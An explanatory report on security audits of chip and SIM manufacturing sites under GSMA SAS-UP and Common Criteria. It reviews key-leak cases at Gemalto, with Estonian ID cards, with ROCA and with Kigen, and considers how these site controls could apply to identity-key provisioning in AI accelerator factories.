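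ANSSI's *Certification critères communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025) sets out the French procedure. The applicant submits the site security target, a work plan and the name of its chosen laboratory. ANSSI registers the project, and the laboratory evaluates the site. An ANSSI official then reviews the laboratory's report and can demand more work before the agency's director general signs the certificate. If the holder later breaks its obligations, ANSSI gives it 30 days to correct the problem, after which ANSSI can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days or withdraw it. Suspension does not affect the certificate's validity, so a customer should ask about suspensions as well as the expiry date.

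An applicant can also ask ANSSI to keep the certificate confidential. A customer who wants to check it must then email the company that requested the evaluation and copy in ANSSI, which will confirm or correct the company's answer. Checking GSMA's public list is much easier.

A product laboratory still has to show that the certified sites work together securely, a step that the Common Criteria guidance calls splicing. For example, a packaging site might assume that its clients encrypt their files, while a client's data center assumes that the packaging site provides an encrypted connection. Both could pass their audits, and the files would still travel unencrypted. The guidance describes splicing as the most critical point in the process, because secure sites don't necessarily make a secure chain. The laboratory also checks that each site has prepared for attackers at least as strong as those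 assumed in the product's evaluation.

If one site in the chain has no certificate, the laboratory can audit it as part of the product evaluation. The audit doesn't give the site a certificate of its own, but the site can apply for one if it wants to reuse the result more widely.

Audit results can also be reused without a site certificate. ANSSI's *Evaluation de composants d'assurance ALC génériques* (2022) explains that a reusable ALC report can come from a product evaluation, a site certification or a separate project. Laboratories pass on the results in a Site Technical Audit Report (STAR). ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025) states that a STAR can be used for other products and shared with other laboratories and certification bodies.

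The *Site Technical Audit Report template* (2018) from SOGIS, the European recognition group, shows what the next laboratory receives. The report describes each service at the site, what enters and leaves, which rooms the site uses and which other sites it depends on. It also lists relevant problems, any exceptions to the MSSR and the checks that the next laboratory must make. Only the site's developer or sponsor, laboratories and certification bodies may receive the report, so a buyer would not normally see the list of problems.

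Before reusing a result, a laboratory has several things to establish:

- The audit is recent enough. In France, results normally remain usable for one year after the visit, or two and a half years if the evaluators used the MSSR.
- The audit covered the work that the new product needs.
- The site still uses the procedures and facilities that the evaluators saw, or ones at least as good.
- The certification body for the new product accepts the report.

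For a visit on March 2, 2026, the French limit would be March 2027, or early September 2028 with the MSSR. A product evaluation that used the report in August 2028 could lead to an EUCC certificate valid for five years. When that certificate expired in 2033, the factory audit behind it would be more than seven years old. Evaluators may have returned to the factory for other products in the meantime, but the buyer of this product can't count on that. BSI's rules include a partial re-evaluation of ALC for an existing product certificate, which could update the evidence.

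Certification bodies accept one another's site audits partly on an informal basis. *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, by the private certification body TrustCB, explains that EUCC does not explicitly define site certification and that the older SOG-IS scheme never formally included it. The Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities nevertheless accepted one another's STARs for more than a decade. TrustCB expects this to continue, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It announced its own site certification scheme on November 28, 2025. When reusing another body's report, TrustCB considers the method behind the report and the issuing body's accreditation and technical competence, according to its *Results reuse from 3rd party Certification Bodies*.

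Following the 2007 guidance on site certification did not guarantee that other countries would recognize a site certificate, even if they used the same criteria. Older claims of wider acceptance therefore need some caution. For example, when BSI certified a factory in Galway, Ireland, that belonged to the identity card company HID, SecureIDNews' *HID receives Common Criteria certification* (2010) reported that all countries following Common Criteria accept BSI's site certificates.

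### A packaging factory in Singapore

Smartflex's site security target, for example, describes a factory on two floors of an eight-story building in Singapore. Two Smartflex companies share these floors, and the building also has other tenants. The companies receive wafers from clients, cut out the chips and mount them on modules or thin sheets called inlays, then test and pack them. If a client asks, Smartflex also loads an operating system and data that the client supplies, a step called "pre-personalization". It destroys or returns rejected chips.

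Smartflex claimed the relevant ALC requirements of EAL6, including ALC_DVS.2. Serma was the laboratory and ANSSI was the certification body. Smartflex marked ALC_DEL as not applicable because clients send their own carriers to collect the chips. It treats the collection as internal shipment, even though the chips go to another company.

It lists seven threats:

- a burglar who has had time to study the site
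- an experienced thief, perhaps working for pay
- a hacker
- an employee or visitor who enters a prohibited area
- an employee who helps an outsider because of bribery or extortion
- a mistake, such as loading the wrong data
- theft during transport

Smartflex admits that its measures "could not completely" stop an experienced thief. It has 17 security objectives to address the threats and its own policies. One requires an alarm to sound while an intruder still faces barriers to anything sensitive, so that guards have time to respond. Another requires staff to account for every chip, good or rejected. The site holds a security management meeting once a year, whereas GSMA expects the factories it accredits to hold one at least every quarter.

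A hacker might try to copy a file of client data for pre-personalization from the network, or an outsider might bribe an employee to copy it. The client encrypts the file before sending it, and Smartflex stores it on dedicated servers and limits who can decrypt it. Smartflex also uses key ceremonies and has two people handle sensitive material. For ALC_DVS.2, evaluators have to decide whether these measures give enough protection against a highly capable attacker.

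Smartflex excludes the integrity of its production machines from its definition of an asset, although it has procedures for maintaining them. An altered machine could copy data while loading it, so a laboratory with a sensitive product should ask how Smartflex detects tampering. Giesecke+Devrient's Beijing document lists the integrity of its development systems as something to protect.

Smartflex also assumes four things outside its control: that clients label what they send, that they provide correct specifications, that they give an address for the finished products, and that the chips' own security features are fully working when they arrive. If a client sends wafers with those features switched off, a thief might be able to read or change data on a stolen chip, even if Smartflex followed every procedure. The product laboratory therefore has to check this last assumption with the client.

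The certificate would be useful evidence for a customer who wanted Smartflex to package chips or load data the customer supplies. It would not help with identity keys that Smartflex generates itself, because the site security target does not include key generation.

Giesecke+Devrient's Beijing office also depends on other sites. It occupies half of one floor, but the company keeps its configuration databases in Munich and its personnel services elsewhere in Beijing. Someone who wanted to change the software might find it easier to attack the databases in Munich, so auditors can't assess the product's security by visiting only the Beijing office.

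### Where the product is delivered

ALC covers a product up to delivery, which in Common Criteria may happen long before a consumer gets the product. Most smart card chips follow a template called the Security IC Platform Protection Profile (PP-0084), which divides a card's life into seven phases.

| Phase | Work | Do the chip's evaluators audit the site? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Developing the card's software | No, the software usually has its own evaluation |
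| 2 | Designing the chip | Yes |
| 3 | Making and testing the chip | Yes |
| 4 | Packaging the chip | Yes, if the maker delivers packaged chips |
| 5 | Building the chip into a card or other product | No |
| 6 | Personalization | No |
| 7 | Use | No |

The chip maker delivers the chip after phase 3 if it sells wafers or bare chips, and after phase 4 if it sells packaged chips. Personalization happens in phase 6, after delivery in both cases. PP-0084 explicitly assumes that companies handling the chip after delivery will protect it during packaging, finishing and personalization. The chip maker provides written guidance, and evaluators check that it is adequate, but they don't visit the personalization factory to check that staff follow it.

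Suppose a chip maker delivers wafers to a card maker, which later writes keys into the finished cards, and an employee of the card maker copies the key file. The chip maker can still truthfully say that its product passed every requirement, because the evaluators only assumed that the card maker's factory was secure.

The gap is narrower for a complete card, because its evaluation can place delivery later than the chip's evaluation does. If the card maker personalizes the cards before delivery, the factory falls within ALC. If a government buys blank identity cards and personalizes them itself, personalization happens after delivery and the evaluation again relies on guidance. For eUICCs, BSI's report on GSMA's template confirms that personalization is a distinct part of the life cycle but doesn't specify whether it comes before or after delivery. A buyer has to find the delivery point in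 each product's security target.

Some initial data also goes into the chip before phase 6. The maker may write a unique identifier or a first key during wafer testing in phase 3, and Smartflex offers to load data in phase 4. An audit of those phases can cover this early work, but its result doesn't apply to a different company that writes the final keys.

A personalization factory can also get its own audit. BSI's certificate for HID's Galway factory covered the initialization and production of electronic identity products, and TrustCB's *Site Certification* includes secure personalization sites. An audit can therefore cover work done after delivery, but the chip's certificate doesn't require one. GSMA does require one for eUICCs, by making SAS-UP site accreditation a condition of the manufacturer's certificate. Buyers of other chips may have to require an audit in their contracts.

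### SAS-UP and Common Criteria compared

SAS-UP gives a SIM buyer more direct evidence about personalization than Common Criteria does. Common Criteria can cover the design offices and wafer plants that SAS-UP leaves out, and it assesses their security against an attacker of a stated strength. A company that depends on both the chip's design and its keys has good reason to ask for evidence from both schemes.

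| | SAS-UP | Common Criteria site audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | GSMA | Mostly national certification bodies, with EU rules for EUCC; some private bodies also certify sites |
| Object | A site that generates data for, personalizes or packages SIMs and eUICCs, or manages their certificates | A site that helps to develop or make a product before delivery |
| Attacker assumed | Employees and outsiders, with or without authorized access | An attacker as strong as the one in the product evaluation, so highly capable for AVA_VAN.5 |
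| Cycle | Normally one year for a first full certificate, then two years (FS.05 version 10.0, 2023) | In France, one year after the visit, or two and a half years with the MSSR (ANSSI, 2025) |
| Publicity | Public list of sites; the site decides whether to share its audit report | Site certificate may be public or confidential; distribution of the STAR is restricted |
| Legal force | Private and voluntary, but necessary for an eUICC manufacturer's certificate | French site certificates have a basis in national law; EUCC has a basis in EU law but is voluntary and does not define a site certificate |

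## Recorded failures and what the audits covered

Companies and governments have published little about how keys for SIMs and smart cards leak. Four cases since 2010 are documented well enough to compare with what the audits covered. As far as anyone has reported, site auditors found none of these problems. Journalists exposed one, and outside researchers exposed the other three.

### Gemalto, 2010 and 2011

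In February 2015, The Intercept published *The Great SIM Heist*, which reported that American and British spies had stolen SIM keys from Gemalto, an Amsterdam-based company that was the world's largest SIM maker. According to the article (Scahill and Begley, 2015), a joint unit of the NSA and GCHQ, the two countries' signals intelligence agencies, broke into Gemalto's internal network. The evidence came from secret documents that the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden gave to The Intercept, including one that GCHQ wrote in 2010.

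Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015), a summary of the article, describes how the spies first got into the email and Facebook accounts of staff at mobile operators and SIM makers. They were looking for employees who might have access to Gemalto's core networks or to the systems that generated Ki, the secret key in each SIM. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that an agency with these keys can listen to calls without asking the operator or leaving a trace on its network. It can also decrypt calls it recorded before it had the keys.

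Gemalto said it knew nothing about the operation until The Intercept contacted it, and its first search found no sign of a breach, according to The Next Web (2015). Six days after the article, Gemalto (2015) published the results of a longer investigation, which concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". Its staff had detected two sophisticated intrusions at the time but could not identify the attackers. In June 2010, someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In July, someone sent an operator emails that falsely appeared to come from Gemalto, with an attachment that could download malicious code.

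The company denied that these attacks could have led to a mass theft of keys. Its account differs from the leaked documents on several points.

| | Leaked documents | Gemalto's findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far the spies got | Into Gemalto's internal network | Only into office networks, which held no SIM keys |
| What they could do | Potentially monitor a large part of the world's mobile traffic | Intercept keys only in rare cases when nobody used secure transfer |
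| Somalia | The spies took 300,000 keys from one operator | Gemalto never sold SIMs to that operator |
| Pakistan | Interception produced no results | Gemalto used its secure transfer system there |
| Gemalto's factories | The company personalized SIMs in Japan, Colombia and Italy | It had no personalization centers in those countries at the time |

Gemalto quotes a figure from the documents that supports its version. Only 38 of 1,719 exchanges of keys, or about 2%, came from SIM suppliers. According to the document, this was because suppliers used strong encryption, which left the other groups much more vulnerable.

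But Gemalto chose which figures to quote, and its evidence does not fully support its denial. It had six days to look for traces of intrusions more than four years old. It found no breach of the production network, but a skilled intruder might have left no traces, or the company might have deleted the relevant logs by then. The Intercept published a reply the same day, which Mok (2015) links to in *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy*. The reply's title suggests that Gemalto could not know what it had missed. Before Gemalto published its findings, the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*, thought it extremely unlikely that the agencies had attacked only one firm. If he was right, other companies' SIMs were also at risk, whatever happened at Gemalto.

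Two of Gemalto's reassurances also need some caution. The company said most of the SIMs in the targeted countries were prepaid cards that lasted only three to six months. That limits how long a thief can use a key on new calls, but the key still decrypts old recordings after the card expires. Gemalto also said the attack could not affect 3G and 4G cards. These cards also derive their encryption keys from a stored secret, so whether the claim holds depends on what the stolen files contained. A thief with that secret would still need any other secret values or private algorithm the operator used, and some files might have included those values.

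Gemalto's factories may well have had SAS certificates in 2010. The company said third parties regularly audited and certified its products, infrastructure and processes, but it didn't name the schemes or the French site. GSMA's public list includes only current certificates, so it doesn't show which sites were certified in 2010.

An SAS audit covers the separation of office and production networks and the encryption of key files in transit, the two controls that mattered most here. Auditors could have checked that a typical customer's files left the factory encrypted, but they would probably have missed an exception for one operator. They would not have found a theft at the operator's end, because they don't audit operators.

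### Estonian identity cards

An Estonian identity card contains a chip with two private keys. The holder uses one to log in to online services and the other to make digital signatures, which have the same legal force as handwritten ones. Estonians can also vote with the card. Gemalto made the cards, and its contract with the state required each chip to generate its own keys and never release the private ones.

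Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, discovered failures in how keys were generated for Estonian identity cards. He did not need access to a factory, because Estonia keeps the cards' certificates in a public repository. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) reports that the manufacturer generated some private keys outside the chip and in several cases put the same key into the cards of different people, who could then impersonate each other. A separate manufacturing fault corrupted the public keys in some certificates, and in one case this allowed full recovery of the private key.

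The first clue was that some cards had the same public key. Two chips that each generate large random numbers have practically no chance of generating the same ones, so a repeated public key suggests that someone copied the key into both cards from outside.

Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) then asked the security company Cybernetica to check the finding. Cybernetica looked for statistical patterns in the keys, because programs that generate RSA keys differ in how they choose numbers. Suppose, for example, that half of the public keys from one chip have a feature that keys from another program never have. One key without the feature proves little, but the chance that the chip would produce 30 such keys in a row is less than one in a billion.

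The corrupted keys were dangerous because the errors could make them easier to break. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and it is secure because nobody can work out the primes from a very large product. With small numbers, 53 × 61 = 3,233. If an error changes the product to 3,234, it becomes 2 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 11, which is much easier to factor. Someone who has all the factors can calculate a private key that matches the certificate.

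Cybernetica counted 74,581 cards whose keys had been generated outside the chip, according to the Postimees newspaper report *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. About 12,500 of them were still in use when the authorities announced the problem in May 2018. Holders had two weeks to replace them before the state revoked the certificates. Parsovs had reported the problem to RIA in February 2017, but the agency did not accept his conclusion without further checks, and a larger crisis over the cards' chips interrupted the work.

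The keys were generated outside the card factory. According to id.ee's official notice *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, the affected cards dated from before October 2014, and their holders had renewed them at police service points using the manufacturer's software. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper thought Gemalto had probably wanted to save time. A chip can take minutes to generate an RSA key, while a computer can do it much faster.

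Nobody has reported any misuse of the keys. Ansper told Postimees that only a very thorough investigation could establish whether someone had stolen any, and that he didn't know if it was possible. Public keys can help show where a private key came from but not whether someone kept a copy.

#### The claims and the settlement

The police, who issue the cards, audited their own service and found that they had not known about the practice. In September 2018, they claimed a contractual penalty of €152 million in Harju County Court, about €2,000 for each affected card. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* quotes a police official who said that, according to Cybernetica's analysts, the breach required Gemalto's knowledge and deliberate action. The report, from Estonia's public broadcaster, puts the number of cards at more than 700,000. That is probably an error, because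 the broadcaster's later report on a further claim, ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*, puts it at more than 74,000.

ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA* reported that Gemalto denied the violation and filed a case against the police. In February 2021, Gemalto agreed to pay €2.2 million to settle the dispute, about 1.4% of the €152 million claim. Accounts of the settlement link it to Gemalto's late warning about the 2017 chip flaw described below, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, was for the keys generated outside the chip. The settlement also doesn't establish whether Gemalto broke the rule deliberately. Cybernetica's analysis is strong evidence of where the keys were generated but weaker evidence of who approved the practice and why.

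#### Why the audits missed it

According to Parsovs, the practice lasted five years and security audits never discovered it. In an article that the University of Tartu republished, Harrik also reports a response from Margus Arm, a senior official at RIA. Arm said that audits check whether an organization meets its requirements, so they can't detect a problem if the requirements themselves are wrong.

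This is a fair description of audits in general but does not fit this case very well. The contract correctly required chips to generate their own keys, but Gemalto's machines did not follow this requirement. The auditors either didn't look at those machines or didn't notice the problem.

An audit that included the service points could have found the problem. Auditors could have recorded the commands a machine sent to a card, which differ depending on whether the chip generates a key or has one loaded into it. They could also have timed some renewals and asked why none took as long as a chip normally needs to generate a key. Searching the public certificates for duplicates would have been easier still and required no site visit.

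The published accounts don't mention an SAS or Common Criteria site certificate for the service points. A certificate for Gemalto's card factory would not normally have covered them, because the renewals happened in police offices after the cards had been delivered. The cards' chips and software had product certification, but Parsovs told Harrik that this had been "just a formality".

In 2021, Parsovs said as far as he knew, nothing fundamental had changed in production to prevent a repeat. He preferred a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious, perhaps one that splits each key between several parties, but thought this needed much more research. Thales bought Gemalto in 2019 and now supplies Estonia's newest cards. Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* describes an eight-year agreement that includes personalization.

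### ROCA, 2017

The chip crisis that delayed the Estonian investigation came from a certified software library, not from how anyone ran a site. Researchers found that the library, made by the German chip maker Infineon, generated weak RSA keys, a flaw now known as ROCA. To save time, the library built its prime numbers with a formula that allowed far fewer possibilities than a random choice. An attacker with enough computing power could therefore calculate a private key from the public key, without touching the card.

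The researchers told RIA about the flaw on August 30, 2017. In November, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, and by the end of March 2018 cardholders had renewed the certificates on 494,000 of them, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). RIA knew of no misuse. The flaw also affected other countries and products. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) estimated that the number of vulnerable keys might reach tens or hundreds of millions.

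In this case, the chips had generated their own keys, as the contract required, so a site auditor who checked this would have found nothing wrong. Statistical tests of the random number generator might also have missed the weakness, because it was in what the library did with the numbers. The product's evaluators were the ones who could have found it, since a site audit doesn't include a mathematical review of the library.

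### Kigen, 2025

Security Explorations, a Polish research lab, spent about eight months studying a commercial eUICC from Kigen before extracting the chip's private key and certificate. The lab sent Kigen proof in March 2025, and Kigen confirmed the result three days later. Kigen paid the lab $30,000 for its work and for keeping the details private for 90 days.

The lab then tested what a thief could do with the key. In one test on Orange's network in Poland, it put copies of its own eSIM profile into two phones. When the second phone was on, it received the calls and texts meant for the first. The first phone's user would have seen no warning. According to Security Explorations, download servers also didn't seem to detect that one chip was requesting profiles from operators in many countries.

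Kigen and Security Explorations still disagree about how serious the flaw was. Kigen stated that an attacker needs physical access to the chip and publicly known keys, and that most eUICCs are not vulnerable. Security Explorations argues that the test profile containing those keys was only one way to attack the chip, and that someone who knew an operator's secret keys might be able to exploit the Java Card flaws remotely.

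The accreditation of Kigen's Dublin site did not extend to the chip's software. The lab also told Kigen that one key was identical on different cards, a detail closer to a site's work. Auditors who compared the records of two chips might have noticed the repetition if a site had created the key as part of each chip's data, but probably not if the key was in the chip's software.

#### GSMA's answers

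In September 2024, before the Kigen case, Security Explorations asked GSMA whether SIM makers have to tell customers about flaws in their products. GSMA replied that it didn't know and suggested asking the makers. It added that SAS requires sites to notify outside parties of security incidents, but not of vulnerabilities in products. GSMA also said that it has no role in the relationship between SIM makers and their customers, so it would not normally know or ask whether operators had received a patch.

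SAS therefore doesn't require a warning if a researcher learns how to extract keys from every chip a factory has made, although this could easily affect more people than the theft of one key file. A contract or national law may require a warning. Kigen said it notified more than 100 organizations directly.

In June 2025, Security Explorations asked how a chip with these flaws could have passed certification. GSMA replied that the vulnerabilities were outside the initial scope of its product certification program and that it was reconsidering that scope. Its eSIM specifications did not require chips to verify application code before running it, although GSMA expected this to change. GSMA also said that other eUICCs were not necessarily vulnerable, because their makers might have added their own protections. The lab's test of a Giesecke+Devrient chip gave this some support, because the method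 used against Kigen's chip did not work on it directly.

GSMA's answer about scope is consistent with its rules but not very reassuring for a buyer. Few buyers would have guessed that the program excluded Java Card flaws of this kind, since the chip's certification was supposed to give evidence that it could resist highly capable attackers and the lab had published closely related flaws in 2019.

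#### Remedies and later certificates

GSMA published a new version of the test profile in June 2025. The standard version no longer lets anyone install applications, and versions that allow it must use confidential keys. Kigen changed its software to block applications in test profiles and added other protections. It said it had already distributed the patch to millions of eSIMs.

Security Explorations could not check the patch independently. Kigen supplies patches only to customers, so it offered to collect the lab's cards by courier, patch them at its own facility and send them back. The lab declined because it wanted to apply the patch itself, as a customer would. In late July, the lab sent Kigen a report on another flaw, which concerned changes to the chip's firmware. The lab said that more than four weeks later, it had still received no reply.

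A patch makes it harder to extract more keys but doesn't disable a key that someone already has. The lab did not know whether Kigen had revoked any certificates. Revoking them could mean replacing the certificates on millions of chips. Waiting for certificates to expire would not help, because the one on the Kigen chip was valid for 100 years and the one on the Giesecke+Devrient chip for 7,984. GSMA's product certifications last five years.

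Kigen has since obtained new site and product certificates. Its SAS-SM certificate for its servers in Dublin runs to June 2027 and covers the delivery of eSIM profiles and the remote management of connected devices. IoT Now's *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale* (2026) carries the company's announcement that its eSIM products have passed GSMA's product certification. The announcement emphasizes security patches but doesn't mention the flaws from 2025 or whether the evaluation looked for similar ones, so a buyer would have to ask Kigen or the certification body.

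### Suspended and withdrawn certificates

There seems to be no public record of any SAS or Common Criteria site certificate being suspended or withdrawn, in these four cases or any other. GSMA's rules allow withdrawal, so the lack of examples might look like a sign that accredited sites rarely fail.

Finding no record of a withdrawn certificate is weak evidence that none has been withdrawn, because GSMA doesn't appear to publish withdrawals. Its list of SIM factories includes only those that are "currently accredited", so a site that lost its certificate would disappear from the list, just as it would if it closed or decided not to renew.

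Comparing old copies of the list helps only a little. The list had 67 SIM factories in April 2024, and Security Explorations counted 74 in July 2025. Seven sites could have joined and none left, or 17 could have joined and ten left. Someone with both copies could find the names that had disappeared, but would have to ask each company why.

Short lapses are even harder to see, because under GSMA rules a lapse doesn't normally change the date of first certification on the list unless it lasts more than three months. If auditors found a serious fault just before a certificate expired in June, and the factory fixed it by August, within the time allowed for repairs, the factory would be missing from the list for about two months and then return with its original date.

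After a longer lapse, GSMA normally resets the date, so a factory that had been in the scheme since 2010 might appear to have joined in 2027. Only someone who remembered the earlier date would notice, and they still wouldn't know whether the site had failed an audit or run out of orders. Supporting sites have no date.

The certificates don't fill this gap. Monty UK Global's certificate, for example, has a section for notes but no record of whether the site has ever failed an audit. Under Kigen's SAS-SM certificate, GSMA and the two audit companies aren't liable for losses from a security breach unless the law requires it. A customer who relied on the certificate and lost money would probably have to seek compensation from the site.

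The lack of reports is some evidence that no large manufacturer has lost certification for as long as a year. If one had, operators would have needed other suppliers and the trade press would probably have heard about it. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about smaller factories, short lapses or thefts that nobody has noticed.

Governments have also kept failures quiet. In 2012, the Estonian authorities discovered a flaw in the chips of all identity cards issued in 2011 and decided not to publish the details. Arm told Harrik that a thief would have needed the card itself to exploit the flaw, and said his agency prefers to fix a problem before announcing it. Nine years later, Parsovs still couldn't find out exactly what the flaw was.

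### The cases by type of failure

Svenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, lists smart card failures by cause and by who found them. According to the list, academics found ROCA and the Estonian duplicate keys. Commercial researchers and manufacturers found some of the others, and in one case an evaluation laboratory worked with a manufacturer. But a list of public cases probably undercounts the faults that site auditors find, because when an audit works, the auditors report the fault confidentially and the site repairs it without the fault becoming public.

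| Type of failure | Case | Control involved | How it came to light | Could a site audit have found it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft in transit | Gemalto, 2010–2011 | Encryption of key files between suppliers and operators | Journalists obtained leaked documents | Only in part: auditors could find unencrypted transfers at the factory but not thefts at an operator |
| Misconduct by the company operating the equipment, which Gemalto denies | Estonian cards, until about 2014 | Generation of keys inside the chip | A researcher compared public certificates | Yes, if it included the machines at police service points |
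| Design flaw | ROCA, 2017 | Choice of prime numbers in Infineon's library | Researchers analyzed the keys | No, this was a matter for product certification |
| Extraction from a chip in the field | Kigen, 2025 | Protection of keys by the chip's software | A research lab attacked a commercial chip | No, except perhaps the key that different cards shared |

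## Applying the site controls to AI accelerator factories

Auditors could have found the Estonian fault only if they had known which machine was supposed to create each key. Makers of AI accelerators have published a fair amount about how a finished chip proves its identity, but very little about the factory machines that give it that identity.

### What the makers have published

NVIDIA's fullest account concerns the H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) explains that the factory burns a unique private key into each chip's fuses, tiny elements that a tester can change only once. NVIDIA keeps the public key but destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. Customers can get a chip's certificate from the chip itself or from an NVIDIA web service, which looks it up by an identifier embedded in the chip.

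The mention of copies suggests that NVIDIA generates the key outside the chip, because a key that had never left the chip would have no copies to destroy. If so, the factory, like an eUICC site that generates key pairs itself, cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy.

For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, NVIDIA states that the factory fuses a private signing key into the chip and that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to it. That statement doesn't cover where the key was before it was fused. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, customers check a single Blackwell chip the same way as a Hopper chip, but the factory step may still differ.

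Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe a chain of five certificates for the H100:

NVIDIA root → model → provisioner → chip identity → attestation

The provisioner key signs each chip's identity certificate, much as an EUM key signs eUICC certificates. The chip then uses its identity key to certify an attestation key, which signs reports on the chip's firmware and settings. Researchers from IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together much of their account of the H100's security from patents, a talk and experiments on the open part of NVIDIA's software. Their sources conflict even on which processor on the chip produces the reports.

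NVIDIA has disclosed more about some of its networking products. Its switch trays have signing authorities for individual manufacturing facilities, under an authority at NVIDIA's headquarters (NVIDIA, 2026). If accelerators work the same way, several factories, some of which contractors may run, can create NVIDIA identities. For the BlueField-3 network processor, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company writes a certificate into write-protected memory during production and that the chip creates further certificates each time it starts.

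The most detailed public description of the factory step is for Caliptra, an open design for a security block that companies can build into their own chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes each step on the tester but not what any particular factory does. It also doesn't explain how to secure the equipment that supplies the keys and certificates, which a site auditor would most want to know.

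AMD and Google don't appear to have published comparable accounts for AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs. Open Se Cura, a Google open-source project, documents a factory setup for the OpenTitan security chip in which a tester connects to a local server and its HSM. Other chips could plausibly use a similar setup, but this isn't evidence of how TPUs get their keys.

For NVIDIA's accelerators, several basic facts don't seem to be public:

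- which company writes the key, in which building, and whether it does so before or after packaging
- whether an HSM generates the key
- who can use the provisioner key, and how many copies of it there are
- how NVIDIA confirms that nobody has kept a private key
- whether outside auditors have checked any of this

### From wafer test to the server rack

Caliptra illustrates what such a factory has to do. A new chip starts in a locked state. The tester unlocks it, checks that it works and writes several password-like tokens into its fuses. Some of these tokens control the chip's later moves between states, and the chip can never return to an earlier state.

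While the chip is in its manufacturing state, the tester starts the step that writes a random seed into its fuses. The chip can generate this seed itself. It derives its identity key from the seed and produces a certificate request and a code calculated with another secret key. The tester sends both to an HSM, which checks the code and signs the certificate. The chip then moves to a production state, which closes most test access.

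CHIPS Alliance describes the whole sequence as taking place at final test, after packaging, but lets manufacturers choose the stage. The table shows a typical route for an accelerator.

| Stage | Work that affects the identity | What someone could copy or misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design and manufacture | The maker builds some secrets into the circuit | Secrets common to every chip of that design |
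| Wafer test | The tester unlocks chips and writes tokens, and perhaps keys | Tokens, or private keys in the tester's memory |
| Packaging | Staff join the chip to its memory and discard failures | Rejected chips that already have keys |
| Final test | The tester writes the seed or key and collects the certificate request | Private keys, or the chance to slip in a false request |
| Certificate server | An HSM signs the request | The signing key, or the right to use it |
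| Board assembly | Staff mount the accelerator and test the board | Whole accelerators, or keys in chips that are still open for testing |
| Repair and return | Engineers may reopen test access | Keys in returned chips |

Writing the key at final test is safer than writing it at wafer test, because chips that break during packaging then contain no keys, and fewer people handle live identities. A Blackwell accelerator has two large chips in one package, so if each received a key at wafer test, the finished product could hold a spare identity that nobody was tracking.

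Caliptra allows two identity certificates, one that uses ordinary elliptic-curve signatures and one that should resist attack by quantum computers. A factory that issues both has two signing keys to protect. An auditor who examined only the elliptic-curve system could miss a leak in the newer one.

Some fuses remain writable after the chip leaves the factory. One NVIDIA repair for certain Hopper GPUs permanently turns off faulty memory channels by programming fuses during diagnostics, before a customer returns the product. A good design locks the identity fuses at the factory, so the repair doesn't imply that anyone can change them. But it made some genuine GPUs fail their security checks under certain driver versions. Staff who get used to harmless failures may ignore one caused by a fake chip.

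### The precedent in packaging plants

The closest precedent is two-step personalization, in which an accredited site puts hardware credentials on a chip and another site later uses them to load the chip's final identity. Phone processors already get such credentials at large packaging companies.

GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Siliconware Precision Industries Co. Ltd* (2024) covers the packaging company SPIL's plant in Taichung, Taiwan. A single customer, apparently Qualcomm, sends production data to its own computers inside the plant. SPIL's tester runs the customer's test program, and the data stays encrypted until the chip decrypts it. SPIL never handles the keys, so GSMA left key handling out of the audit. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Amkor Technology Korea Inc K3* (2023) describes nearly the same arrangement at Amkor's plant in Incheon.

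An accelerator maker could copy this model by placing its own server in a contractor's plant and controlling all the keys. The packaging company would need to protect the server and count the chips, and the maker's own site would need a separate audit covering the keys. SPIL's certificate depends on a certificate for Qualcomm's San Diego site, which generates the data and controls the process. A customer who read only SPIL's certificate would learn that the plant was secure, but not who could read the keys.

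To decrypt its data, the chip must already contain a key. Another question for the chip's designer is whether every chip has the same key, which neither certificate specifies. If they all do, a thief who extracted it from one chip and had recorded the plant's network traffic could read the credentials of all the others.

Samsung, which makes chips as well as phones, keeps key management separate from production. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd* (2025), for its site in Yongin, South Korea, lists another Samsung site, in Hwaseong, for key management.

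#### Would the existing certificates cover accelerators?

Several packaging plants have had certificates from one scheme or the other.

| Plant | Scheme | Certified work | Printed expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASE, Kaohsiung, Building K7 | SAS-UP | Personalizing and packaging wafers; hardware credentials for packaged chips until December 2024 | March 2026 |
| SPIL, Taichung | SAS-UP | Hardware credentials for packaged chips | October 2026 |
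| Amkor K3, Incheon | SAS-UP | Hardware credentials for packaged chips | July 2025 |
| Amkor T6, T1 and T3, Taiwan | Common Criteria | Testing, cutting and storing wafers and chips, with pre-personalization if needed | May 2027 |
| ASE Korea, Paju | Common Criteria | Packaging smart card chips | January 2026 |

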